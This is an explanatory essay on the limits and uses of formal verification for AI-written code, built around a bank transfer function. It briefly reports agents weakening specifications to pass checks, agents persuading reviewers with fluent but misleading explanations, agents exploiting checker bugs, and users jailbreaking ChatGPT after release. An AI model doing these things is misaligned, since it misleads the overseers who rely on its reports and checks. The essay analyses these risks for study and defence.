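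Energy use raises the same difficulties. An analyser can add up the estimated energy use of each instruction, and PRISM and Storm can calculate the expected total for a model. The estimates are harder to get right because energy use also depends on the data and the chip's temperature. For requirement 6, the bank would do best to set a deadline on each database call, test under heavy load, and monitor the real response times.

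### Rounding, memory order and neural networks

Floating-point numbers, the usual way to store fractions, have limited precision. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. If a verifier models balances as exact real numbers, it can prove that the contract's equations hold even though the running code breaks them. A verifier can model the rounding exactly, but multiplication and division make the formulas very large, so this works best for short calculations.

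For longer calculations, a better method is to prove a limit on the error. Each basic operation returns its exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻⁵³ for ordinary sizes of numbers. Adding a million wages that total $1 billion can therefore be off by roughly

10⁶ × 2⁻⁵³ × $10⁹ ≈ $0.11.

Someone must then decide whether 11 cents matters. For `transfer` there is an easier solution, which is to store whole cents as integers.

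Even a careful model can miss a concurrency problem. Suppose two transfers from account a use flags to avoid paying out the same $100 twice. Each sets its own flag to 1, then reads the other's, and goes ahead only if it reads 0. The four operations can interleave in six ways, and in each, at least one transfer reads 1 and waits. But on x86 and Arm processors, a core may hold its own write in a buffer while it reads, so both transfers can read 0 and pay out the money.

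Under weak memory, one thread's writes can become visible to other threads out of order, and a model checker that only tries different orders of the operations will miss the resulting faults. Specialised tools can explore these extra behaviours in small programs, and experts have proved individual locks and queues correct by hand in proof assistants. Large systems avoid the problem by letting only a few heavily checked components access shared memory without locks. If every other access uses a lock, checking the ordinary interleavings is enough for the rest of the code. Safe Rust rules out unprotected access to shared memory, but it can't stop two transfers from each reading a balance under a lock, releasing the lock, and then both spending the same money.

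The bank might have `transfer` call a neural network that scores how suspicious each request is, from 0 to 1. The code around the network is easy to verify. The contract can require `transfer` to hold every request that scores at least 0.9, and the proof works for any network because it makes no assumption about the score.

Properties of the network are much harder to check. The bank might want a guarantee that raising the amount, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), so each unit has two cases, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can rule out most combinations by calculating the range of values each unit can take. This allows useful guarantees for small networks and for small changes to the input, but not for networks the size of a large language model.

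If the bank calls a language model over the internet, it usually can't inspect the model's neural network. The model may also give different answers to the same text, and Trail of Bits notes that an update can change a model's behaviour even with its randomness setting at zero. A proof about the earlier version wouldn't cover the updated one.

### Have AI provers moved the limit?

AI systems have clearly helped with proofs that are long but routine. The proofs of Signal's protocol covered confidentiality at the level of machine code, and it is hard to imagine people writing them by hand in four weeks. AI systems can also supply the invariants that relate two copies of a program, or the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs, and the checker rejects any that are wrong.

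There is less evidence for the other properties. The proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries covered only single-threaded programs. Lahiri lists concurrency and side effects among the open problems and adds that language models struggle with quantifiers and ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. *Formalization of security* (2026) found relatively few machine-checked developments that deal with hyperproperties, so AI provers also have fewer examples to build on. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) asks whether programmers will see the gains that AI has brought to mathematics. He points out that programmers use several families of logic, including temporal logic in TLA and separation logic (for reasoning about memory) in Iris, as well as Lean's kind of logic.

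More proving effort helps with some of the obstacles and has no effect on others:

| Property | What a better prover can help with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted transfer settles | Finding the proof | The real scheduler must be fair, and no log can show a violation |
| No leak in the response | Linking the two copies of the program | Someone must list everything the customer can observe |
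| Constant time | Proofs about compiled code | The processor's timing must match the model |
| 99% within 200 ms | Building and checking larger models | Failure rates must come from measurement |
| Floating-point results | Proving limits on the error | Someone must decide how much error is acceptable |
| Weak memory | Proofs of locks and shared data structures | The processor must follow its published rules |
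| Neural networks | Covering larger networks | The bank must know exactly which network runs |

Rice's theorem limits what can be checked in principle, but it rarely stops a team, because the team only needs a proof of one program and can rewrite that program if the proof is too hard. An agent could move the code that writes the response into a function that receives the customer's own data and whether the transfer succeeded, but not b's balance. The text of the response then can't reveal anything about b beyond whether the transfer succeeded, so the reviewer only has to examine why a transfer might fail, which in the example leads directly to the cap.

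## Requirements that resist formal statement

The bank's last two requirements are that customers understand the confirmation screen and that the bank holds suspicious transfers for review. A better prover can't help with either, because nobody knows how to write them as formulas. The table gives four reasons why a requirement can be hard to formalize. In each row, the software can satisfy the formula that stands in for the requirement without giving the bank what it wants.

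| Obstacle | What the bank wants | Formal stand-in | How the stand-in fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term has no sharp boundary | Hold suspicious transfers | Hold every transfer above $10,000 | A thief sends $9,900 three times |
| People are the judges | Customers understand the screen | No sentence on it has more than 12 words | "Transfer accepted" makes customers think the money has arrived |
| Nobody has modelled the effect | Reviews prevent fraud | No held transfer leaves without a reviewer's approval | Reviewers get 2,000 cases a day and approve them unread |
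| Nobody has noticed the need | Something the bank hasn't thought of | All the conditions written so far | A blind customer's screen reader skips the amount |

### Terms without a boundary

If n is the amount, the stand-in for "suspicious" is

hold ⇔ n > 10,000,

which Dafny could check almost instantly. Investigators at the bank would agree about the clearest cases of suspicious transfers and disagree about many others. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe "harm" in the same way, as a vague predicate with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed.

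A bank that wants software to hold suspicious transfers can settle disputed cases by setting an exact rule, such as holding every transfer above $10,000, much as the law sets an age of adulthood. But this is not the rule the bank wanted. Suppose an experienced investigator would hold ten transfers on one day, three of them above $10,000, and that 197 ordinary payments for houses and cars are also above that amount. Software that meets the specification would hold all 197 ordinary payments and miss seven of the ten transfers the investigator would hold.

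Adding clauses helps only up to a point. The bank could add up each customer's transfers over 24 hours, which would catch a thief who sends $9,900 three times in an afternoon, but not one who waits a day between payments. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy can match people's judgement well in normal situations but stop matching it once someone optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Here, the thief optimises for the proxy by spacing out transfers to stay under the limit.

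A rule that holds every transfer a neural network scores at 0.9 or more still leaves "suspicious" undefined, because the vagueness is now in the network's score. Developers still have to test whether a score of 0.9 matches what an investigator would find suspicious, using cases that investigators have already judged. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from 0 (none) to 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts), and they place logical formulas that rely on learned components, such as this network, at level 4.

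### Qualities that people judge

The bank can make requirement 7 precise by requiring that, after seeing the screen, at least 90% of customers can correctly answer how much they sent, to whom, and whether it has arrived. But no analysis of the code can establish this, because it depends on the customers, so the bank has to ask them. If 46 out of 50 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%, so that result doesn't show that the screen meets the target. If an agent later rewords the screen, the bank has to ask again.

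Keles compares a software system's database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify exactly, and its user interface to the seat, for which there are guidelines, customer demands and matters of taste but no formula. Maintainability has no formula either. A team can limit the length of functions and how deeply conditions nest, but an agent can meet both limits by cutting one clear function into five with meaningless names.

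In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) cite an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in any real production system. They call such code unverifiable by definition, which goes too far. For example, a verifier can prove that a refused transfer always produces a refusal message with the right amount in it, though it can't prove that customers will know what to do next.

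### Effects and needs outside the model

In October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The station's radar signals were bouncing off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith concludes that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

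Smith argues that people design a system around a model, which keeps some features of the world and leaves out the rest. They write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof then shows that the two agree, but not that the model fits the world. Smith wants computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations don't establish that the model fits the world either, since people build them from the same kind of model. Fetzer's objection concerned the physical computer, whereas Smith's applies even if the computer works perfectly.

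The bank's substitute for fraud prevention has this weakness. In the model, a held transfer waits until a reviewer decides. The model omits the reviewer's caseload and the possibility that a scammer is on the phone telling the customer what to say to the bank.

But moonrise is easy to predict, and a designer who had thought of it could have put it in the model, so Thule is also an example of a need that nobody had noticed. Two of Smith's other examples involve only unnoticed needs. If a specification requires a program to find numbers A and B such that A × B = C, the program may return 1 and 14 when C is 14. If someone adds that neither may be 1, it can return −1 and −14. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power use, volume and cost has not ruled out one that throws things across the kitchen when the door opens. Contracts between people work because the parties use common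 sense to fill such gaps.

Needs like these may be easy to formalise once somebody notices them. The bank's rule about retries takes one line. But people mostly notice them when the software is in use, through complaints, incidents and near misses. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, responds to Smith by pointing to a large collection of computer failures. Some came from carelessness, and others were subtle enough that only experience revealed them.

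Nancy Leveson, who writes about software safety, goes further in a column that egdaylight quotes: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If that is right, proving that code meets its requirements would prevent few accidents. The claim fits machinery and aircraft better than it fits security. When an attacker uses a malformed file to overwrite a program's memory, the code has violated a requirement that nearly everyone shares.

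Smith also grants that proofs are useful, because trying to construct one forces people to state their model in full, and they often find bugs along the way. His remark that proofs could handle only programs of several hundred lines is long out of date, but his main argument doesn't depend on program size.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues objected that program verification lacks the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a theorem, in which peers read the proof, retell it, find other proofs and use the result elsewhere. They thought nobody would do this with a program verification, which is long, shallow and dull, so people would have to accept it on blind faith or not at all. They also thought that an automatic verifier would reject every real program, because any large human artefact is imperfect, and that changing a single line would make a proof useless.

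Later work has contradicted most of these predictions. CompCert and seL4 are real programs with proofs of important properties, and agents can now repair a broken proof within hours. Nobody reads the longest proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that nobody needs to, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People still engage in the social process that De Millo and colleagues valued, but they now apply it to the checker and the definitions.

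Their other objections have held up better. One is that a program is formal but its requirement starts out informal, so getting from the requirement to the program must involve an informal step, which no proof can cover. Another is that agreement between a specification and a program is worth something only if people derived them independently. In practice, when the two disagree, people adjust both until they match, and agents have been known to weaken the specification to get a match.

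Complexity alone does not prevent a requirement from being stated formally. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. A specification of that payroll would be long and tedious to write, but every line could be exact.

De Millo and colleagues also warn of what they call the Titanic effect, in which people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so it fails badly when it does fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, left out provisions for handling errors because they thought verified programs shouldn't have any errors. The bank would make the same mistake if it proved `transfer` correct and then switched off the monitor that compares balances.

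### When an agent optimises only the specified part

Leaving something out of a specification does more damage when someone works hard to score well on the rest. Suppose an agent has ten hours for `transfer`. It spends f hours on qualities that the specification covers, such as correct balances, and u hours on qualities that it doesn't, such as readable code and clear messages. Both have diminishing returns, so let the value to the bank be

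√f + √u, where f + u = 10.

| f | u | Specified part, √f | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An agent rewarded only for the specified part moves down the table. If it starts at two hours, the bank benefits at first, so the early results look good. The total peaks at 4.47 with the even split. After that, the score rises from 2.24 to 3.16 while the total falls to 3.16. The last hour does the most harm, since it adds 0.16 to the score but takes 1.00 from everything else.

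Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and an AI system optimises a score that depends on only J of them, with J < L. The person wants more of every attribute, but each uses up a limited resource and has a minimum. Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise one that the score includes, so the state wouldn't be final. In the example, the final state is the point where u reaches 0.

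They note that such a state need not be bad, and in the example the bank still gets 3.16. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- For every value v, the possible states worth at least v form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than v.
- At least one attribute missing from the score can fall low enough.

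If the first condition holds, optimising any incomplete score eventually brings the total value down to v or below, however low v is, provided that the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. If the first condition does not hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete score.

Square roots can't show this because u stops at 0. But an agent working on existing code can also destroy quality that is already there, for instance by tangling two modules together to save time. Let u go below zero to represent that, keep f + u = 10, and let the value be

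−e^(−f) − e^(−u).

The even split has a value of about −0.01. The agent ends at a value of about −2.7 if u can fall to −1, and about −148 if u can fall to −5. In both cases the specified part improves by less than 0.01.

The theorem assumes a fixed score and a system that never stops improving it, and it doesn't establish how soon the losses begin. A contract differs from a score because code either meets it or doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops. If `transfer` meets its contract after five hours, the agent gains nothing by working on the contract for the other five. Whether it uses those hours to make the code readable depends on what else the bank rewards. If the bank also rewards finishing early, the agent will stop after five hours. The theorem is a better guide to open-ended targets,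 such as speed, cost or the number of tests passed.

A score can also fail by including the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a score includes a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards the real one. Reaching the real goal earns a much larger reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate goal therefore gives a higher average score, so the system never pursues the real one. Similarly, if a bank gave its software a small reward for each transfer held for review, the software might hold nearly all of them.

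Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything outside the score, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. A frame condition that lets the agent change only `transfer` does something similar for code, although it can't make the new function readable. The other is to keep changing the score. At each review, the person picks the attributes where a little more resource would add the most value. At f = 9 and u = 1, another hour on the unspecified part is worth about three times as much as one on the specified part (0.50 against 0.17 at the margin), so the bank should tell the agent to work on readability.

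The second remedy works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often people review them. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice in the model is to switch the agent off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

Evidence from real projects fits this pattern only loosely. Functional tests wouldn't detect the code smells in AI-written commits or the lasting complexity in projects that adopted Cursor. The Indian Express describes a January 2026 Carnegie Mellon University study, possibly the one on Cursor, which found that AI tools can degrade code in ways that slow projects down over time.

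Agents may write more complicated code regardless of how it is checked, so none of this shows that they gave up quality to pass the checks. A direct test would have the same agents do the same tasks with and without readability in the score, then have people try to modify the code without knowing which condition produced it. Until someone runs that test, the theorem is a reason to expect some loss of quality, but the size of that loss in ordinary software is unknown.

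### The case for accepting only formal claims

A team might still decide to accept only machine-checkable claims from its agents. If an agent describes a change as "robust handling of edge cases", it isn't clear what would make that false. If it claims instead that every call with n > bal(a) leaves all balances unchanged, a single counterexample would refute the claim, and two reviewers would understand it the same way.

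Formal claims also protect reviewers from persuasion. A fluent explanation can convince a person or another AI system that a function is safe when it isn't, and an agent trained on reviewers' approval has an incentive to write such explanations. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on the explanation. An agent can still exploit a bug in the checker, but fixing that bug protects everyone who uses it, while there is no comparable fix for reviewers' susceptibility to persuasion.

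A specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Safe Rust enforces memory safety, which removes a whole class of bugs from every program written in it. Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow properties that would be valuable soon, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that AI hardware works only in a permitted location.

Stand-ins are also safer if they err in a known direction. For requirement 8 the bank could use

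released ⇒ the customer has paid this account before, or a reviewer has approved the transfer.

Software that meets this condition will hold many innocent payments. It will also let through payments to a dishonest payee whom the customer has paid before, and a reviewer can still make a bad decision. But no payment to a new account leaves without a person's approval, and nobody had to define "suspicious". Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative conditions of this kind, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary.

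The benefit of the restriction depends on how people use the time it saves. If a proof of the contract lets reviewers spend the afternoon on the confirmation screen, the bank benefits from both the proof and the extra review. If management sees "verified" and cancels the review, the bank moves towards the bottom row of the table.

### Can anyone prove that an AI system is harmless?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply formal methods to AI systems themselves, including ones that act in the physical world. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

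- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The paper has 17 contributors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It argues that tests aren't enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. It also compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

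Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing the specification is difficult. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of what happens after people follow the advice, while guaranteeing that it never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Learning the specification from human preferences has problems too, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different sets of preferences.

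They also reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With an ε of one in 10,000, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. So the guarantee weakens quickly for a long-running system unless the model is extremely good.

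They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system might plan well using a model that no person can inspect, and it can correct its mistakes as it goes, whereas a proof has to cover everything in advance. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

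*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave the most detailed criticism. It argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the check covered only bugs in the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so a perfect proof would not reduce the other 80%. Dickson notes that engineers model physical structures such as bridges but treat the results as estimates, not guarantees.

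Much of the dispute is about commercial machines that synthesise DNA. A proof that such a machine will never produce anything harmful would be very valuable, but Dickson thinks it would require simulating a virus in a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to simulate a body would also be missing. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it is unclear even how to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

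A commenter on the essay calls this a straw man because Dalrymple and colleagues propose the narrower goal of synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a fair reply, but a list of known pathogens only approximates "harmful DNA", just as the $10,000 limit only approximates "suspicious". Blocking everything on the list may be well worth doing, but a new virus that isn't on it gets through.

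In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time directly on what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, favours using AI to write verified software as one part of a range of safety work. But he thinks it can't replace research on the safety of AI systems, because hand-written logic won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

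At the other extreme, Max Tegmark, a physicist who contributed to the guaranteed-safe paper, argues in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. As evidence that such bounds are possible, he describes a neural network that had learned to add. Researchers extracted its algorithm, wrote it in Python, and proved in Dafny that it works for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is also an unusually favourable one because everyone agrees on what addition is.

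Events since 2024 have favoured each side on a different point. Dickson expected that advances in AI would not greatly help formal verification until it was too late. This looks wrong for proofs about programs, such as those for Signal, and Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. But these proofs needed models of processors and operating systems, not of viruses, voters or bank customers, so they provide little evidence about Dickson's other objections.

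Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but thinks it is hopeless to try to verify software whose correctness depends mainly on its users. He wants people to say that they have verified particular properties of a program rather than the program itself, which is close to what Smith asked for in 1985. For requirement 8, the bank could then say it had verified that no payment to a new account leaves without a reviewer's approval, but not that suspicious transfers are held.

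## Deciding whether to accept the code

Someone at the bank still has to decide whether `transfer` goes live. The bank may have proofs, a checked design, test results and a user trial, but no formula turns these into a yes or no. It can take the requirements one at a time:

1. List every requirement, including those with no formal statement.
2. Choose a check for each, and write down what result would count as a failure.
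3. Run the checks, and record what each pass establishes and what it leaves open.
4. Name a person who either accepts what is left open or refuses the release.

The team has to decide which result counts as failing before it measures, because a team that has just measured 98.7% against a target of 99% will easily find reasons why 98.7% is good enough. The person in step 4 needs the authority to refuse the code and some knowledge of the subject. For example, an engineer can judge how likely the database is to lose a write, but not how many confused customers the bank can tolerate.

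| Requirement | Check | What a pass establishes | What remains | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Balances change by exactly n | Proof of the code | True for every permitted input | Assumptions about the database, compiler and hardware | Lead engineer |
| 2. No overdrafts | Proof of the code | `transfer` never overdraws an account | Other programs that change balances | Lead engineer |
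| 3. No double payment on a retry | Model checking, conformance tests | The design pays once in every case explored, and recorded runs follow the design | Code that no test ran | Head of payments |
| 4. Transfers eventually settle | Model checking, conformance tests | They settle in the model if the scheduler is fair | Whether the real scheduler is fair | Operations manager |
| 5. No leak of the other balance | Information-flow analysis, timing tests | The text reveals only what the bank permits, and the tests found no timing difference | Small timing differences | Privacy officer |
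| 6. 99% of answers within 200 ms | Load tests, monitoring | The target holds at the tested load | Busier days and outages | Operations manager |
| 7. Customers understand the screen | User trial | Most customers like those in the trial understand it | Other customers, later changes of wording | Product manager |
| 8. Suspicious transfers are held | Labelled sample, human review | The share of known suspicious transfers that the software holds | Fraud that nobody has recognised yet | Head of fraud |

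Only the first two rows contain a proof about the code itself, so saying "the transfer feature is verified" would mislead anyone who thought it covered double payments or fraud.

Conformance tests are more useful when they force an awkward order of events. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) tests a stock counter with one item left and two callers. A faulty version checks the stock in one step and reduces it in another. The test holds both callers after the check and then releases them, so the stock falls to −1 every time. The bank could similarly run a test that cuts the connection after the money moves but before the reply leaves.

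A timing test can only find differences above a certain size. Suppose response times have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the bank sends 10,000 requests for each of two secret balances. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

20 × √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.28 milliseconds,

so the test will usually detect a difference of 0.8 milliseconds or more. The privacy officer has to accept the risk of a smaller one. A limit on requests reduces that risk. With only 100 requests for each balance, a customer's standard error is 2.8 milliseconds, far too large to reveal a difference of 0.8.

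Getting 46 correct answers out of 50 was not enough to show that the confirmation screen meets the 90% target. If 190 out of 200 customers answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the screen passes.

Suspicious transfers are rare, so a random sample would contain hardly any. Suppose the bank collects 200 past transfers that investigators judged suspicious, and the software holds 184 of them. The software then probably holds between 87% and 95% of all suspicious transfers, at least for the kinds of fraud that investigators already recognise. The bank also needs a sample of ordinary transfers. If the software holds 1% of those and the bank handles 100,000 a day, reviewers get about 1,000 innocent payments daily. At five minutes each, these take 83 hours a day to review, which is too much for a fraud team of three. The bank would have to reject the release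 even though the software caught most of the fraud.

Passing other checks can't make up for a failure like this. The bank can send the code back, release it with restrictions (such as a $100 limit for a trial group), or change the requirement and record who agreed to the change.

The checks also have to outlast the conversation in which an agent wrote the code. Eisele suggests that a planning document can expire once the code exists, but that any rules that still apply belong in the build, where the next agent will encounter them.

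### Where proof is worth its cost

Whether to prove a requirement depends on the harm from a failure, how often the requirement changes, how easily people can state it, and the price of the alternative. A rough calculation combines these. Let L be the loss from one failure, q the yearly chance of a failure with the best alternative to a proof, and r the yearly chance with a proof. Over T years, the proof is worth its cost if

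(q − r) × L × T > c + k × m × T,

where c is the extra cost of the first proof, k is the number of changes a year and m is the cost of updating the proof for each change. A requirement that is hard to state raises c, and it also raises r because the specification is more likely to be wrong. Cheap and thorough tests lower q.

Suppose an overdraft bug would cost the bank $5 million, and a proof lowers the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.1%. Over five years the proof saves $225,000 on average. If the proof costs $20,000 and each yearly update costs $2,000, the five-year total is $30,000. A mistake in the rule that chooses which help page appears after a refusal might cost only $20,000, so with the same probabilities a proof saves $900 on average. If that rule changes every month, the updates alone cost $120,000 over five years. The bank would be guessing at most of these numbers, but the gaps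 are wide enough that it should prove the overdraft rule and not the help-page rule even if the guesses are somewhat off.

Galois suggests that for software suited to formal verification, such as compilers and cryptographic libraries, proofs are "merely expensive" once a good specification exists. Yet almost none of the security-critical components in use have such proofs, so these components are an obvious place to focus effort.

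Formal verification is getting less expensive. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool built by a university researcher and her colleagues completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. The article covers a startup that the researcher has since joined, and it doesn't establish that the two projects had the same scope. Even a much smaller saving would make proofs worthwhile for many more requirements.

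Cheaper proofs reduce c and m but don't correct a wrong specification. The same article reports that Antithesis, a software testing company, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the code with its own tests. It also reports that Apple verified its cryptographic library but updates it cautiously because the audits take so long. For a bank that needs to fix a payment bug the same day, such a delay might matter more than the cost of the proof.

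Formal work on a design can be useful before there is any code. Category Labs started formal work on its blockchain's balance checks when it had only a design document, and found the first bug within a few weeks.

### How Amazon develops Cedar

Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules, is a well-documented case of dividing effort between proofs and tests. A developer might write a rule that interns may not create task lists, and Cedar's engine then allows or denies each request. A mistake in the engine could give people unauthorized access to data in any application that uses it.

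*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The team writes a readable model of the engine in Lean and proves properties of it, such as that a single applicable "forbid" rule is enough to deny a request. Programmers write the production code separately in Rust. Every day the team runs both versions on millions of generated rules and requests and compares the answers. For parts without a model, such as the parser, it uses property-based tests.

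The team considered deploying the Lean code instead, but few programmers know Lean, and the C code that Lean generates would be difficult to debug. It also considered proving the Rust code correct, but in 2024 it thought the tools weren't ready. Agents have since used Aeneas to verify thousands of lines of Rust, so a team starting now might choose differently.

At the time, the Lean model had 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs. The tests found 21 more, 10 by comparing Rust with Lean and 11 by checking properties of the Rust code alone. Sometimes the Lean model was wrong, as when it rejected a valid internet address. In another case, Lean and Rust measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature after deciding that it confused users more than it helped them.

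Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three were in functions that no test called, three needed malformed input that the generators never produced, and three needed very unlikely input. One of these last three made the part of Cedar that checks rules for errors run forever. The team found it while trying to prove that the check always finishes.

Coverage figures made the tests look better than they were. One generator reached every line of the code it targeted, but 35.5% of the conditions it wrote were simply "true" or "false", which exercise very little. A newer generator produced such conditions 9.7% of the time.

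According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), Cedar joined the foundation in October 2025 at the "Sandbox" level, which is for early projects. Lean's page on Cedar describes Amazon's rule of releasing a new version only if the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports the time spent on a newer part of Cedar, a framework for tools that answer questions about the rules, such as whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. The models took 158 hours and the proofs 505. With the framework in place, the models and proofs for five such tools took one working day. A Rust version now runs in production at Amazon, and daily random tests check it against the Lean version. Later changes took less time than the original work, but when Cedar gained dates and times, updating its main model and proofs still took 26 working days, including time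 to resolve ambiguities in the proposal. Updating SymCert took another 8.

People who worked on Cedar wrote most of these accounts, but the accounts are more credible because they list missed bugs. They also make clear that the proofs are about the Lean model, not the Rust code.

Amazon took a different approach with another authorisation engine. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how a team wrote a replacement in Dafny and compiled it to readable Java, so the proof applies to the source of the deployed program. The team still compared the new engine with 10¹⁵ production samples before deployment, because a proof couldn't show that the specification matched the existing system's behaviour.

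### Assurance cases

The bank's table puts the checks side by side, but a single requirement can depend on several kinds of evidence at once. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects them. It starts with a claim, divides it into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. For requirement 3, the claim is that a retry never moves the money twice, and it depends on four others:

- The design pays at most once for each identifier. TLC found no violation.
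- The code follows the design. The conformance tests, including forced crashes, found no difference.
- The database saves the payment and the identifier together. It did so in every test in which an engineer cut the power.
- The bank keeps each identifier for longer than any phone keeps retrying. An engineer compared the two settings.

If any of these four is false, money can move twice. The last is easy to overlook because none of the bank's tools checks it.

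Disselkoen and colleagues point out that Cedar's method could supply what the software researcher Daniel Jackson calls a dependability case, with proofs as evidence for the design and tests as evidence for the code. They also cite work on a radiation therapy system, which found that building such a case can clarify the assumptions behind models and tests.

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. The writer starts from the conclusion that the system is acceptable and looks for supporting evidence. A reviewer then tends to check whether each piece of evidence supports its claim, and may not ask which claims are missing. AI agents make this worse because they can write a fluent argument for almost any code.

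The bank can counter this by asking another person or agent to try to cause a double payment. The case should record what they tried, since "we know of no double payments" means little if nobody looked for one. It may help to hide the existing evidence from them, as the blogger who attacked lean-zip did. An independent attacker can still overlook the same things as the writer, such as how long the bank keeps identifiers, in which case neither will test them.

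### What a verification report should disclose

Keles wants to replace the label "formally verified software" with claims about named properties, each with a precise account of what has been proved, what hasn't, and what is trusted without proof. The label was less of a problem when a proof took years of work, because other experts examined the result and readers could assume that researchers wouldn't risk their reputations on a trivial property. An agent can now produce a proof that nobody has examined, so readers learn much less from the label alone.

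A dispute over a cryptographic library shows how a short label can mislead. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in Cryspen's library libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi's complaint is about what happens when nobody clearly communicates which code the proofs cover.

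Kobeissi's company is in a public quarrel with Cryspen, which is a reason to read his account with some care. But Cryspen accepts much of the principle. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) maintains that he has always explained to users what his team verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions. He adds that Cryspen has begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

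For `transfer`, a useful report could fit on one page:

- **Properties:** A successful call moves exactly n and changes no other balance. No call overdraws an account.
- **What the proof covers:** The source code of one named version, not the compiled program.
- **Assumptions:** The bank's list of five, with the tests it ran on each.
- **Specification:** Its full text, who wrote it, who read it, and how many deliberately wrong results it rejected.
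- **Tools:** The verifier and solver, with their versions.
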